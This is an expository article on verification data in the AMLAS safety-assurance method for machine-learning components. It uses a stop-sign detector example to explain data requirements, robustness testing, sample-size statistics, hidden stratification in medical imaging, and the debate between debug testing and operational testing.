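# Verification data for the safety assurance of machine learning

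## What is verification data, and what is it for?

Developers train a machine-learning model on labelled examples, such as photographs in which someone has outlined and named every road sign. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The trained model contains no rules that a safety engineer could read line by line, so most of the evidence that it is safe has to come from running it on cases it was not trained on. Verification data is the set of cases used for this check when a failure of the model could hurt someone. A separate team gathers the data, keeps it hidden from the developers, and runs the model on it once the developers consider the model ready for release.

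The standard for this check comes from a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) adopts a common definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. Standards and regulations for nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control already require safety cases (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*). Under this definition, a safety claim applies only to the given application and environment. A sign detector that is safe on British roads may be unsafe on German ones, and a detector can be allowed to miss more signs if the car has another way of noticing junctions.

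AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, is the University of York's method for building the safety case for a single machine-learning component. In its six stages, engineers define what the component does and which hazards it could contribute to, turn the resulting safety requirements into requirements on the model, specify and gather data, train and select a model, verify it, and deploy it in the larger system, where they monitor it. Each stage produces part of the safety argument and the evidence for that part, and a problem at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, York's public page on the method, links to published uses in satellite wildfire detection, emergency braking for pedestrians and sepsis treatment. The method mainly addresses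 supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples before deployment.

### From a hazard to a requirement

Paterson and colleagues explain the method using a hypothetical stop-sign detector in a self-driving car. The detector takes one frame at a time from a video camera, draws a rectangle (a bounding box) around each object and names it. The hazard is that the car misses a stop sign, enters the junction at speed and hits someone.

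Engineers could set a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. Dividing it by the number of stop signs a car passes in that distance gives the permissible probability of missing any one sign. The camera captures many frames of each sign, so engineers can then work out how many of them the detector must get right for the car to respond. The car's top speed and its worst braking on a bad road determine how far from the sign this must happen. Paterson and colleagues set three safety requirements for the component. It must detect a stop sign correctly in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. It must report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, because a needless stop could cause a collision from behind. It must also place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

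These requirements still describe what happens on the road, but an engineer can score a model only on its outputs. The next step is therefore to derive ML safety requirements from the hazards of the whole system. These are measurable demands on the model's performance or robustness. For performance, Paterson and colleagues require a mean average precision of at least 0.90 in detecting stop signs.

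Precision is the share of reported signs that are real, and recall is the share of real signs that the detector reports. The detector attaches a confidence to each box, and if engineers lower the confidence required to report a box, recall rises and precision usually falls. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, ∫₀¹ p(r) dr, where p is precision and r is recall. Mean average precision is the average of this value over classes of object, so for stop signs alone the two are equal. A box counts as correct only if it overlaps the true box sufficiently. Overlap is measured by intersection over union, the area that the two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together.

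A single requirement, an average precision of 0.90, now replaces three component requirements, but a detector can meet it and still fail one of the three. Suppose a detector finds 90% of signs without a single false alarm and never finds the other 10%, however low the confidence threshold. Its average precision is exactly 0.90, so it passes. If each frame shows one sign, it also misses signs in 10% of frames, where the safety requirement allows 5%. Paterson and colleagues ask for a justification that the chosen threshold satisfies all three component requirements, and they list the definition of precise metrics among the open questions. The figure of 0.90 is probably best read as an illustration of the form such a requirement takes.

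The robustness requirement is that the same 0.90 must hold across the following conditions.

| Feature | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | none, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark |
| Obscuration | none, 10%, 50% |
| Damage | none, minor, severe |

Each row is a dimension of variability, a feature of the operating domain that changes and may affect the model. The operating domain, called the operational design domain in the car industry, is the range of conditions in which the system should work. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) treats a fly on the camera lens as part of the operating domain, but assigns a cracked lens to a separate "failure domain" because it is a failure elsewhere in the system. Even this small table gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations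 before impossible ones are removed.

### The three data sets

The third stage of AMLAS produces three separate sets of data. Developers build and tune the model with the development data. They also hold the internal test data, which they keep out of training and use to test each candidate model. The results help them decide whether to do another round of development and which candidate to put forward. In the stop-sign example, several candidates pass, and the developers choose among them by weighing missed signs against false detections.

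The verification data is not used until the fifth stage, when an independent team runs the chosen model on it to decide whether the safety case can include the claim that the model meets its ML safety requirements. If not, work resumes on the training, the data or even the requirements. The internal test results are not enough on their own to support that claim. The developers chose the model by its score on the internal test set, so that score is likely to overstate its performance.

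*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case for a component that recognises pedestrians for an emergency braking system. The development data and internal test data support its argument about the training, while the verification data supports its argument that the model meets the requirements. For the second argument, the engineers have to support the claims that the test results satisfy the requirements, that the data suffices to check what the requirements intend within the operating domain, and that the test platform is representative of the platform in operation. They have to justify the verification data itself because a perfect score on an easy dataset would leave the requirements largely unchecked.

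The names of these sets are confusing because machine learning and safety engineering use the same words for different things. In machine learning, developers validate a model throughout training. Ashmore and colleagues describe this validation as the frequent evaluation that the development team uses to calibrate the training algorithm, and AMLAS accordingly counts "validation data" as development data. To a software engineer, validation is an independent assessment of whether a system satisfies its users' needs. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of practical methods for AI safety, takes its definitions from ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. There, verification determines whether a product meets given requirements, and validation determines whether those requirements are adequate to guarantee safety, usually through extensive trials of the whole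 product in real conditions. Verification data can show whether the stop-sign detector reaches 0.90 in fog, but no amount of it can show whether 0.90 in fog is enough to prevent collisions, which is a question of validation.

The term "test data" is hardly clearer. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) describes the common practice of dividing one collection into a training part and a test part, then reporting the model's performance on the test part. In AMLAS's terms, that part is internal test data at best. *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (2020) similarly warns that a validation set split from the training data is easy to obtain but may not suffice for deployment. One reason is that both parts of a split collection share its gaps. If nobody photographed stop signs in heavy fog, neither part contains any, so testing on one of them can't show how the model performs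 on such signs.

### Making a model work and making it fail

Developers choose development data to make a model work, so they want it to cover ordinary cases and as many unusual ones as they can collect. The verification team aims to do what Hawkins and colleagues call "testing the models to breaking point". In their view, this takes a different mindset, because the people gathering the data are looking for realistic ways the model may fail in use. Ashmore and colleagues had already allowed verification sets to include deliberately chosen elements that would be inappropriate in the training data.

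This aim calls for a different kind of measurement from average accuracy. For example, a detector might be tested on 1,000 images of stop signs, 20 of them in heavy fog. If it finds every sign in clear air but misses 15 of the foggy ones, it finds 98.5% of the signs overall but misses three out of four in heavy fog. The average is correct for that mixture of images, but the robustness requirement concerns the detector's performance as each condition varies, and an average over mostly clear images can hide a failure in one condition.

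Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a vehicle's stopping distance from temperature, humidity and precipitation. Testers run it on evenly spaced values of all three, and it operates safely at all but three points. Three failures would barely change an average over a large grid. According to the guidance, though, the testers may need more data around those points to determine the exact conditions in which the model becomes unsafe.

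The stop-sign detector has a similar breaking point for fog. Paterson and colleagues suggest adding increasing amounts of artificial fog to the verification images until the detector's performance falls below 0.90. In their plot, which is illustrative and does not report a real experiment, this happens at a fog level of 0.5. If that level is thicker than any fog expected in normal operation, the safety engineer can argue that the detector satisfies the robustness requirement for fog. The test sets a limit on the conditions of use, but does not by itself indicate how often the detector will fail on the road.

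### Words for the qualities of data

The two aims require different qualities in the data. AMLAS names four, which come from the survey by Ashmore and colleagues: relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. For verification data, AMLAS keeps the requirements for relevance and accuracy but drops those for balance and completeness.

Data is *relevant* if it comes from the operating domain or adequately represents it. In the stop-sign example, the images come from Germany but the car will drive in the UK, so the team has to remove images of signs that do not apply on British roads.

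Data is *accurate* if its labels and measurements match the truth. Paterson and colleagues require each box to enclose the whole stop sign even when part of it is hidden, so outlining only the visible part is an error. Such errors can matter a good deal. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal diagnosis in which the same model made 30% fewer errors when three specialists settled the labels by adjudication instead of a majority vote.

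*Balanced* data has enough samples of each class or feature of interest, ideally equal numbers. For the road-sign data, this means equal numbers of each sign in the Highway Code, so the developers discard surplus speed-limit signs. *Complete* data contains all the identified conditions and their combinations. Paterson and colleagues ask for samples of every viable combination of the features in their table, and when heavy rain turns out to be scarce, they add synthetic images of it. Balance can be judged by counting samples within the data set, whereas judging completeness requires comparing the set with the operating domain.

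"Representative" is the most ambiguous of these words. Paterson and colleagues use it to explain relevance. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022) calls for test data that is "fully representative" of the factors influencing the model. It also calls for the data to cover all relevant operational conditions, which comes close to completeness. In the narrower statistical sense, which keeps the word distinct from the others, data is *representative* if conditions occur in it in the same proportions as in real use.

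Those proportions make up the *operational profile*, which is how often each kind of input occurs in use. A car in a coastal town might pass 3% of its stop signs in fog, and the same model inland only 0.5%. Both cars can have the same operating domain, including fog, but their profiles differ. A representative set for the coastal car would have fog in 3% of its images, while a set balanced over the table's four fog levels would have it in 75%.

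## Which demands on development data are lifted for verification data?

AMLAS lifts the demands for balance and completeness. Paterson and colleagues state this in one sentence with little argument, so the reader has to infer the reasoning from the purpose of each of the four properties. That reasoning is stronger for balance than for completeness, and the AMLAS texts are not fully consistent on either.

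### What the four properties do for training

A model learns whatever links the inputs in its training data to the labels, including links that won't exist when the model is used. The demand for relevance guards against this. Ashmore and colleagues mention medical records in which patients who already have a diagnosis carry distinctive identification numbers. A model can learn to predict the diagnosis from the number, which doesn't help with a new patient. Viewpoint can also make data irrelevant. Hawkins and colleagues suggest requiring the sensor position in every sample to match that on the vehicle, which excludes aerial photographs of roads.

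Accuracy matters because training pushes the model towards the labels even when they are wrong. Suppose a detector must place pedestrians within 50 centimetres of their true position. A pedestrian covers many pixels, so labellers need a rule for which part of the body marks that position. Hawkins and colleagues propose the part closest to the roadway. Sometimes the true label is unclear. Ashmore and colleagues, for example, ask whether a person walking astride a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist.

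The argument for balance is that training minimises a loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels over all the training samples, so a condition with few samples has little influence on the result. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, for which 93.6% of the training patients were male. Hospitals would use the model on women as well, so in their view the developers should have had an explicit requirement for balance between the sexes. The harm from an imbalance is harder to predict, and Ashmore and colleagues list the effect of unbalanced features on a model's behaviour as an open problem. They also note that giving rare samples more weight, a common remedy, can be ineffective in deep networks after many passes through the data.

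A balanced set can still be incomplete. It might contain equal numbers of two animals but show one mostly on snow and the other mostly on grass, so that a model can tell them apart by the background alone. Ashmore and colleagues define completeness to include suitable combinations of features, which this set lacks. They also recommend searching for large empty regions in the space of possible inputs, because a model that receives an input from the middle of such a region has no training data near it.

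### Why a test can do without balance

The mix of training images can determine which detector goes into a car. Suppose that training could produce either of two stop-sign detectors. Detector A misses 2% of signs in clear air and 40% in fog, while detector B misses 5% in clear air and 10% in fog. If 2% of the training images contain fog, A misses 0.98 × 2% + 0.02 × 40% ≈ 2.8% of all the signs and B misses 5.1%, so training that minimises misses selects A. If half the images contain fog, A misses 21% and B misses 7.5%, so training selects B. The choice switches from A to B when more than one image in eleven contains fog.

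Suppose that the developers have finished detector A and a separate team tests it. It misses 2.8% of signs on a test set with 2% fog and 21% on a set with 50% fog, but on both sets it misses 2% of the signs in clear air and 40% of those in fog. If w_c is the share of the test set that comes from condition c, and m_c is the miss rate in that condition, the overall miss rate is Σ w_c m_c. The testers' choice of shares w_c doesn't affect the rates m_c, because the detector is already finished. An imbalance in the test set therefore changes only the average, and the team can avoid this effect by reporting each condition separately, provided that each has enough images for a reliable estimate.

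This holds only if nobody uses the average to make a decision. Developers use internal test data to choose between candidates, and in the example they would choose A if the set had 2% fog and B if it had 50%. Paterson and colleagues contrast verification data with development data and do not mention internal test data at this point. The example suggests that internal test data should stay balanced, or at least that developers should compare candidates separately for each condition.

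Relevance and accuracy are different because a fault in either corrupts the rates m_c themselves. If the testers photograph fog with a camera unlike the car's, they measure the miss rate for the wrong camera. A wrong label can turn a correct detection into an apparent miss, or hide a real miss. Among 20 foggy images, two wrong labels can move the miss rate by ten percentage points. Labels are probably least reliable for the cases a verification team seeks out, such as half-hidden signs, so accuracy may matter even more in verification than in training.

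### What a counterexample can refute

The argument for dropping completeness is that a single failing condition refutes a requirement that must hold in every condition, however many other conditions the test set lacks. If the detector's average precision is 0.70 in heavy fog, it does not meet the requirement of 0.90 at every fog level, and adding the missing images of damaged signs would not change that.

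What counts as a counterexample depends on the requirement. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector whose bounding boxes must each be at most 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that encloses the pedestrian. One oversized box on a realistic image is enough to show that the detector fails this requirement. The stop-sign requirements concern rates. The detector may miss a sign in up to 5% of frames, so one missed sign doesn't show that it fails. A counterexample must be a whole condition group in which performance falls below the threshold, with enough images to rule out bad luck.

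Testers can still find such a group from individual failures. Ashmore and colleagues describe how testers can tabulate features of the failing images, such as car model, surroundings and brightness, then look for a pattern. They might find that the machine-learning model misses white cars driving away from the camera on forest roads.

The robustness requirement for stop signs can be interpreted in three ways. If engineers vary one feature at a time, the detector could fail at any of 21 levels. If they test every combination of levels, it could fail on any of up to 1,728 combinations. If they average the results over all the images, failure in a single group is not enough to refute the requirement, and the balance of the set matters again. The argument from counterexamples works only under the first two, stricter interpretations, so the team should choose one of them before the test.

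A more serious limitation is that an incomplete set is enough to reject a model but not, on its own, enough to accept one, and a safety case needs grounds for acceptance. A detector that passes in 300 of the 1,728 combinations might still fail in the other 1,428. Paterson and colleagues accept that complete coverage is unlikely to be possible for most real systems, and they recommend adding other forms of verification, including mathematical proof where the model is small enough. Incomplete verification data therefore seems to be permitted partly for practical reasons.

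### Unbalanced and unrepresentative

A balanced training set differs from real use, as does a test set filled with fog. In the road-sign example, the developers merge several rare wildlife warnings into one class to balance the number of signs per class, although drivers do not meet these classes equally often. The objection that a test set should look like real use could therefore be made against a balanced training set too.

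The following invented figures show how three sets of images could differ in fog alone.

| Fog level | In proportion to use | Balanced | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 25% | 10% |
| Low | 2% | 25% | 10% |
| Medium | 0.7% | 25% | 30% |
| High | 0.3% | 25% | 50% |

The verification set is neither representative nor balanced. Developers already depart from representative proportions so that the model learns the rare conditions, and the verification team does so to measure performance in those conditions.

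Paterson and colleagues still require each image to resemble those from the camera in operation. An engineer can check this resemblance and the label one image at a time, but balance and completeness are properties of the whole collection. AMLAS broadly keeps the demands on each verification image and lifts those on the collection, whereas several laws and standards require the collection itself to be representative.

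### The wording in 2021 and 2025

York's researchers have not always put it this way. In guidance based on their survey, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson tell teams to generate verification data independently and to achieve the same four properties in it (*2.3.1 Sufficiency of training data*). They also tie the completeness of a test directly to the completeness of the data (*2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*).

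Hawkins and colleagues took a similar approach in the 2021 AMLAS guidance. In Activity 7, the team generates the development, testing and verification data sets to meet the data requirements. In Activity 8, it checks all three against those requirements for relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. Claim G3.3 in the safety argument is that all the data in these sets satisfies the requirements. The verification results must also show coverage of the dimensions of variability "and combinations thereof".

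In a note in the same guidance, Hawkins and colleagues recommend that verification data focus on challenging conditions within the operating domain, advice that is hard to reconcile with the demand for balance. Their example is a car using high beam in fog, on a rainy day with ice on the road, while another vehicle approaches on the wrong side. They consider such a case unlikely to appear in development data, which is meant to reflect normal operation.

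In 2025, Paterson and colleagues stated explicitly that verification data "does not need to be balanced or complete". Yet they kept a data argument pattern that seems to require both. An argument pattern is a template for part of a safety case, with blanks for the details of a particular system. This pattern's top claim is that the data used to develop and verify the model is sufficient, and Paterson and colleagues apply it to all three data sets. The pattern supports that claim with separate claims that the data meets its requirements for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. They also write that all the data sets would ideally be perfectly balanced. A team that followed the pattern literally would have to claim that its verification set was balanced even if it had deliberately included a disproportionate number of foggy scenes.

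The conflict disappears if each data set has its own requirements. The 2021 guidance partly supports this interpretation. In it, a balance requirement specifies "the required distribution of samples in the data sets", which need not be equal, and a completeness requirement specifies how complete the development data must be. A team could therefore require equal numbers of each road sign in the development data and at least 300 images at the most severe level of each feature in the verification data. Each set could then meet its own balance requirement. The worked example counts somewhat against this interpretation, because Paterson and colleagues give a single list of five data requirements and do not limit any of them to one set.

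Another possibility is that the data pattern is meant to establish only that the team built each set as specified. Paterson and colleagues leave the question of whether the verification data is good enough to the verification stage, where claim G5.9 is that the test data is sufficient to verify the intent of the ML safety requirement in the operating context. The case for the specification itself would then fall under G5.9. This reading combines well with separate requirements for each set.

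A stricter interpretation would keep all four demands on verification data but let the team justify departures from them. Hawkins and colleagues already require a justification for any discrepancy between the data and its requirements, and for unbalanced classes in particular. The team could easily justify a deliberate emphasis on hard cases.

The mismatch could also be an oversight. The 2025 pattern follows the 2021 description closely, but two claims numbered G3.2 and G3.3 in the 2021 text appear in it as G2.2 and G2.3, which are numbers from the previous stage. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that nobody revised the figure very carefully. Neither text settles the question, so it is probably safest to write separate requirements for each set, which lets an assessor check the verification data against the purpose it serves.

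The change in wording matters more for completeness than for balance. A team can stop collecting equal numbers of samples for each condition and still report every condition separately. But if it also stops recording which combinations it has tested, it will struggle to support G5.9, because it can't argue that the gaps are harmless without knowing where they are.

### What the permission does not cover

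The permission does not extend to irrelevant or impossible inputs. Paterson and colleagues want cases that are realistic but likely to be problematic, and their completeness requirement covers only viable combinations of features. Ashmore and colleagues also describe robustness tests that use pseudo-random inputs, which need not be realistic. Such tests may expose faults worth fixing, but the detector's result on an image that no camera on the road could produce neither supports nor refutes the claim that it meets a requirement about the operating domain.

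Verification data must still be labelled correctly. Wrong labels are a particular risk when testers alter existing images to make them harder. Hawkins and colleagues describe a cancer classifier that must tolerate rotations of a chest X-ray by up to 15 degrees. The team can make the extra samples by rotating real X-rays one degree at a time, but it has to adjust the labels to match. If a label marks a region of the image and the team doesn't move it with the image, the test will count a correct answer as a mistake.

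A team also can't use the permission to leave out a known hazard without giving a reason. Hawkins and colleagues require at least one verification activity for every ML safety requirement. The robustness requirement for stop signs includes damage among its features, so a set without damaged signs leaves part of that requirement untested. Hawkins and colleagues accept that collecting images of a young child crossing in front of a fast-moving car is impracticable, but they still require a clear rationale for leaving them out.

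Smaller gaps need an explanation too. In another example from Hawkins and colleagues, a classifier for 43 road signs must work at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of obstruction, which gives 16,856 combinations. A systematic check might find no image of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain in the early morning. Hawkins and colleagues expect the team to identify this gap and explain why it is not a problem for the safety of the system, but they do not insist that the team photograph such a sign.

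## Why test on hard and rare cases instead of typical ones?

A random sample of real use contains few examples of any rare condition, so testers who want evidence about one must either collect an enormous sample or search for examples. Searching takes much less effort, but the failure rate on the examples found doesn't directly show how often the model fails in use. Software engineers have debated this trade-off since at least the 1980s, and both sides have arguments that apply to learned models.

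### How many cases a claim needs

The stop-sign detector must report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1% of frames. Suppose a team wants to show that it meets this limit in dense fog. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the detector would make no such error in N independent foggy frames with probability 0.99^N. The team wants this probability to be at most 5%, so it needs N ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, or 299 frames. An error-free result would be even less likely at a higher rate, so if the detector makes no such error in all 299 frames, the team can claim with 95% confidence that its rate in dense fog is below 1%.

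The number of frames needed depends on the claim. A 5% limit on the failure rate needs only 59 frames without a failure. If the team decides in advance to tolerate one failure, the 1% limit needs 473 frames.

Now suppose that dense fog makes up 0.1% of use. A random sample contains one foggy frame per thousand on average, so the team needs about 299,000 frames to get 299 foggy ones, or about 328,000 for a 95% chance of getting that many. If the team specifically collects foggy frames instead, it needs only 299 frames in total.

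The calculation holds only if the frames are independent. Successive frames of one sign are nearly identical, so the team should count separate encounters with signs rather than frames. A test car that passes 200 stop signs a day would take about four years to pass 299,000. The foggy cases must also be a fair sample of dense fog, because the team can learn little about fog elsewhere from 299 encounters on one road on one morning.

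Targeted collection solves the problem of rarity, but there can still be too many combinations of conditions to cover. The robustness requirement for stop signs lists six features with 21 levels in total. Each image has one level of every feature, so 1,196 well-chosen images can include at least 299 at every level. To have 299 images of each of the 1,728 combinations, the team would need 516,672 images.

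Even a large study of real use can leave small groups poorly measured. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) compared AI with human readers on 45,602 women and found no notable differences across the subgroups tested, but 25 of the 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 positive cases. In a group of 35 whose X-rays came from Siemens machines, the AI arm's sensitivity, or recall, was 5.7 percentage points lower. The 95% confidence interval ran from 14.3 points lower to no difference, so the study can't rule out a large gap in that group.

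### Why difficult combinations are missing

A dataset can contain many frames with fog, ice or high-beam headlights but none with all three, let alone all three and a vehicle approaching on the wrong side of the road. Suppose fog appears in 2% of frames, ice in 1%, high-beam headlights in 5% and a wrong-way vehicle in one frame per 100,000. If these features were independent, all four would appear together in one frame per ten billion.

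But such features are not independent, as Hawkins and colleagues point out, so a combination can be more or less common than the multiplication suggests. Fog and ice both tend to come in cold weather, whereas drivers have a reason to avoid high beam in fog, because the fog reflects the light back at them. A team therefore can't work out how common a combination is from how common its parts are, or assume that a large collection will contain it.

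The way people collect data widens the gaps in its coverage of rare cases. Drivers postpone journeys when the roads are icy, and no responsible team would stage a wrong-way vehicle on a public road. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) cites work that fills such gaps with dedicated collection or synthetic data.

A rare condition is worth testing if the model is likely to fail in it or if a failure would do unusual harm. Rarity alone is not a good reason, since some rare cases, such as a stop sign next to a circus tent, are probably easy to detect. Hard cases can also be fairly common, as half-hidden signs are. Missing half the signs in a condition that makes up 0.1% of use adds only 0.05 percentage points to a detector's overall miss rate. But if that condition is ice, the car needs more distance to stop, so each late detection is more dangerous than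 usual.

### What an average can hide

If a model's overall miss rate is m, its miss rate in a group that makes up a share w of all cases can be as high as m/w, capped at 100%. For example, a model that misses 2% of all cases could miss 20% of the cases in a group that makes up 10% of the data, and every case in a group that makes up 2%.

Published tests often don't resolve this uncertainty. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (2026) reviewed 545 studies of 252 radiology products. Only 77 studies (14%) reported performance by sex, age, race or ethnicity.

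In one medical imaging study, an average score hid a dangerous weakness. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a neural network that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat the condition with a chest drain, a tube that shows up on the X-ray. A radiologist reviewing the cases the network missed noticed that many showed no drain. The researchers then labelled the test images by whether they showed a drain and scored the network on each group separately.

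They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with the condition than to one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The overall AUC was 0.87, but it was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The network had apparently learned to treat the drain as a sign of pneumothorax. About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, so the overall AUC mostly reflected performance on patients who were already being treated, rather than on untreated patients, for whom the condition can be fatal.

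Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term *hidden stratification* for data containing unrecognised groups of cases that may affect performance. Their other examples are less alarming. A hip-fracture model found 98.1% of 643 fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. They report this difference as statistically significant, but it depends on about four missed fractures. A model for limb X-rays had an AUC of 0.91 overall and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. The original labels marked only 60% of the images with that disease as abnormal, so some of the model's apparent errors may have been labelling errors.

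Since Oakden-Rayner and colleagues published their study in 2020, researchers have looked for hidden groups automatically. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm that sorts images into 15 groups by their appearance and the model's predictions. On a test set of 22,281 chest X-rays, the algorithm consistently found groups on which the model's accuracy was below 60%, compared with about 90% on most groups. The researchers found no groups with accuracy that low when they divided the same images by recorded attributes such as age and sex.

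The study's most extreme result, an accuracy of 5% on one group of 738 skin lesion images, needs careful interpretation. Only 17 of the lesions were malignant, so nearly all the errors were benign lesions that the model called malignant. The algorithm used the model's predictions to form the groups, so it could easily gather these false alarms into one group.

Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) avoided this problem in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* by grouping X-rays only by their mixture of coarse and fine detail. Performance varied more between these groups than between random groups with the same sizes and proportions of disease, and in some tests it varied nearly twice as much.

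Some models may not have such gaps, at least in the groups that researchers check. *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification* tested another pneumothorax model and found that it performed no worse in any chosen subgroup than on the whole test set, within a margin of 0.05 in AUC. The study appears on the website of Harrison.ai, a vendor of such models, so an independent replication would be useful. Still, a high average leaves open whether a model has a hidden failure.

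### Testing to find faults and testing to measure reliability

In software engineering, one side of the dispute favoured partition testing and the other favoured random testing. In partition testing, testers divide the possible inputs into subdomains, for example by which part of the program they exercise, and test inputs from each. Studies from 1984 onwards mostly compared how likely each method was to find at least one failure. Random testing did surprisingly well, though it seldom beat partition testing, and researchers could construct cases in which partition testing was much better.

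Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, argued that this was the wrong comparison, because a tester can find many failures that users will almost never meet. They compared *operational testing*, in which testers draw inputs according to the operational profile, with *debug testing*, in which testers choose inputs that they expect to cause failures. Their measure was the failure rate that remains after programmers have fixed everything the testers found.

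Their model divides the inputs on which a program fails into separate failure regions. The chance that an input in real use falls in region i is qᵢ, and the chance that a debug test falls in it is dᵢ. When a test hits a region, programmers remove the whole region without causing new failures. After T tests, the expected failure rate in use is

- Σ qᵢ(1 − dᵢ)^T with debug testing
- Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)^T with operational testing.

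Each term is a region's contribution to the failure rate multiplied by the chance that every test has missed it.

With a single region and tests of equal cost, debug testing is better whenever d > q. If the costs differ, so that the budget pays for either T_D debug tests or T_R operational tests, and d and q are small, debug testing is better when d × T_D > q × T_R. For example, if a targeted image costs 100 times as much as a random one, it has to be more than 100 times as likely to expose the failure.

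With several regions, debug testing is certain to be better if it is more likely to hit each of them, which is a strong assumption. Frankl and colleagues call the opposite situation the "debugger's nightmare". Testers keep finding failures and programmers fix them all, but the program hardly improves because those failures are negligible in use.

Which method leaves the lower failure rate can also change as testing goes on. In one of the paper's examples, a program has one region with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and 19 regions with rates of 1 in 10,000. The debug testers are good at finding the large region but almost never find the others. After 400 tests, debug testing leaves an expected failure rate of 0.00226, slightly better than the 0.00250 from operational testing. The two methods are equal at about 1,318 tests. After 10,000, operational testing has reduced the rate to 0.0007, while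 debug testing has reduced it only to 0.0019.

Debug testing also depends heavily on how good the testers' intuition is. Frankl and colleagues consider a program with one region that causes failure in 1% of uses and five that each cause failure in 0.1%, for a total failure rate of 1.5%. The target rate is 1%, and the testers can run six tests. The debug testers run one test in each of six subdomains, each containing one region, and have only a 1% chance of finding the large region.

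| Method | Chance of finding each small region | Expected failure rate afterwards | Chance of reaching the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debug, perfect intuition | 100% | 0.99% | 100% |
| Debug, good intuition | 70% | 1.14% | 17.6% |
| Debug, weaker intuition | 50% | 1.24% | 4.1% |
| Operational | about 0.6% | 1.44% | 5.8% |

To reach the target, the testers must find either the large region or all five small ones. Debug testers with perfect intuition always find the small ones but almost always miss the large one, so the expected failure rate is 0.99%. (Frankl and colleagues print 0.10%, which does not follow from their assumptions.) Even the weaker debug testers are far more likely than operational testers to find any given small region, but their chance of finding all five is only about 3%, so they reach the target less often than operational testers, although they do slightly better on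 average. Frankl and colleagues call the example somewhat contrived, and its failure rates are much higher than would be acceptable in a safety-critical system.

The model measures the importance of a failure only by how often it occurs, but for safety, a rare fatal failure can be worse than a frequent nuisance. The paper acknowledges this limitation and suggests applying the analysis separately to failures of each severity. When the failures of concern are already very rare, debug testing is the only method with any hope of finding more of them. But it can't demonstrate how reliable the program has become, and doing so would take an infeasible amount of operational testing.

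### What carries over to learned models

The assumption of a perfect repair fits learned models badly. A programmer can often correct the faulty line, but retraining a network to fix one failure changes parameters that affect its outputs on many other inputs. Retraining on more foggy images might improve the detector in fog and make it worse in glare. Hawkins and colleagues note that it is hard to tell how to change a model to fix a problem found in testing. They also warn that developers can find a model that handles one failing example but not others of the same kind.

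Finding a failure therefore improves a learned model less than the equations imply, but it still helps a verification team decide whether to accept the model. If the detector fails in dense fog, the team can reject it, or the safety engineers can exclude dense fog from the operating domain. Excluding fog comes closer to the perfect repair in the equations, because it removes the failure region from use and leaves the model unchanged. This works only if the car can recognise dense fog and stop relying on the detector.

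Software testers' idea of a good test also applies to machine learning, with some risk. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) defines a good test set as one that exercises the system with problematic inputs. Sahu and Carlan built such sets for a component that recognises stop signs and one that identifies railway tracks. Measured performance fell in both cases, which they took as evidence that the added data was effective. Harder cases are expected to lower performance, but wrong labels or unrealistic images can lower it too. A team that keeps whatever lowers the score may fill its test set with mistakes, so it has to check each new case for relevance and accuracy first.

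The two methods need not be as opposed in verification as they seem in the software dispute. A team can use its judgement to choose dense fog as a condition, then draw 299 cases at random from the dense fog that cars encounter on the road. This is operational testing within one condition, and it supports a statistical claim about dense fog. A collection of the hardest foggy images anyone could find would not support that claim in the same way.

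### The case for typical data

Testing on a random sample of real use measures how the system will perform for the public. If cars pass a million stop signs a day, the number they miss depends on the overall miss rate, which developers can estimate from a random sample of that traffic without knowing which signs are hard to detect. To estimate the same rate from a set of hard cases, they must also know how often each condition occurs. A random sample also tends to reveal the most frequent failures first, so developers can start with the fixes that prevent the most failures.

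Typical data can also reveal failures that nobody thought to look for. Testers who choose hard cases rely on their own idea of what is hard, but a model can fail for reasons that would never trouble a person. If an unknown condition makes up 0.1% of use, a random sample of 2,995 cases has a 95% chance of including at least one example. One example may not be enough to reveal the failure, since the model could get it right by luck. Someone also has to study the errors and notice the pattern.

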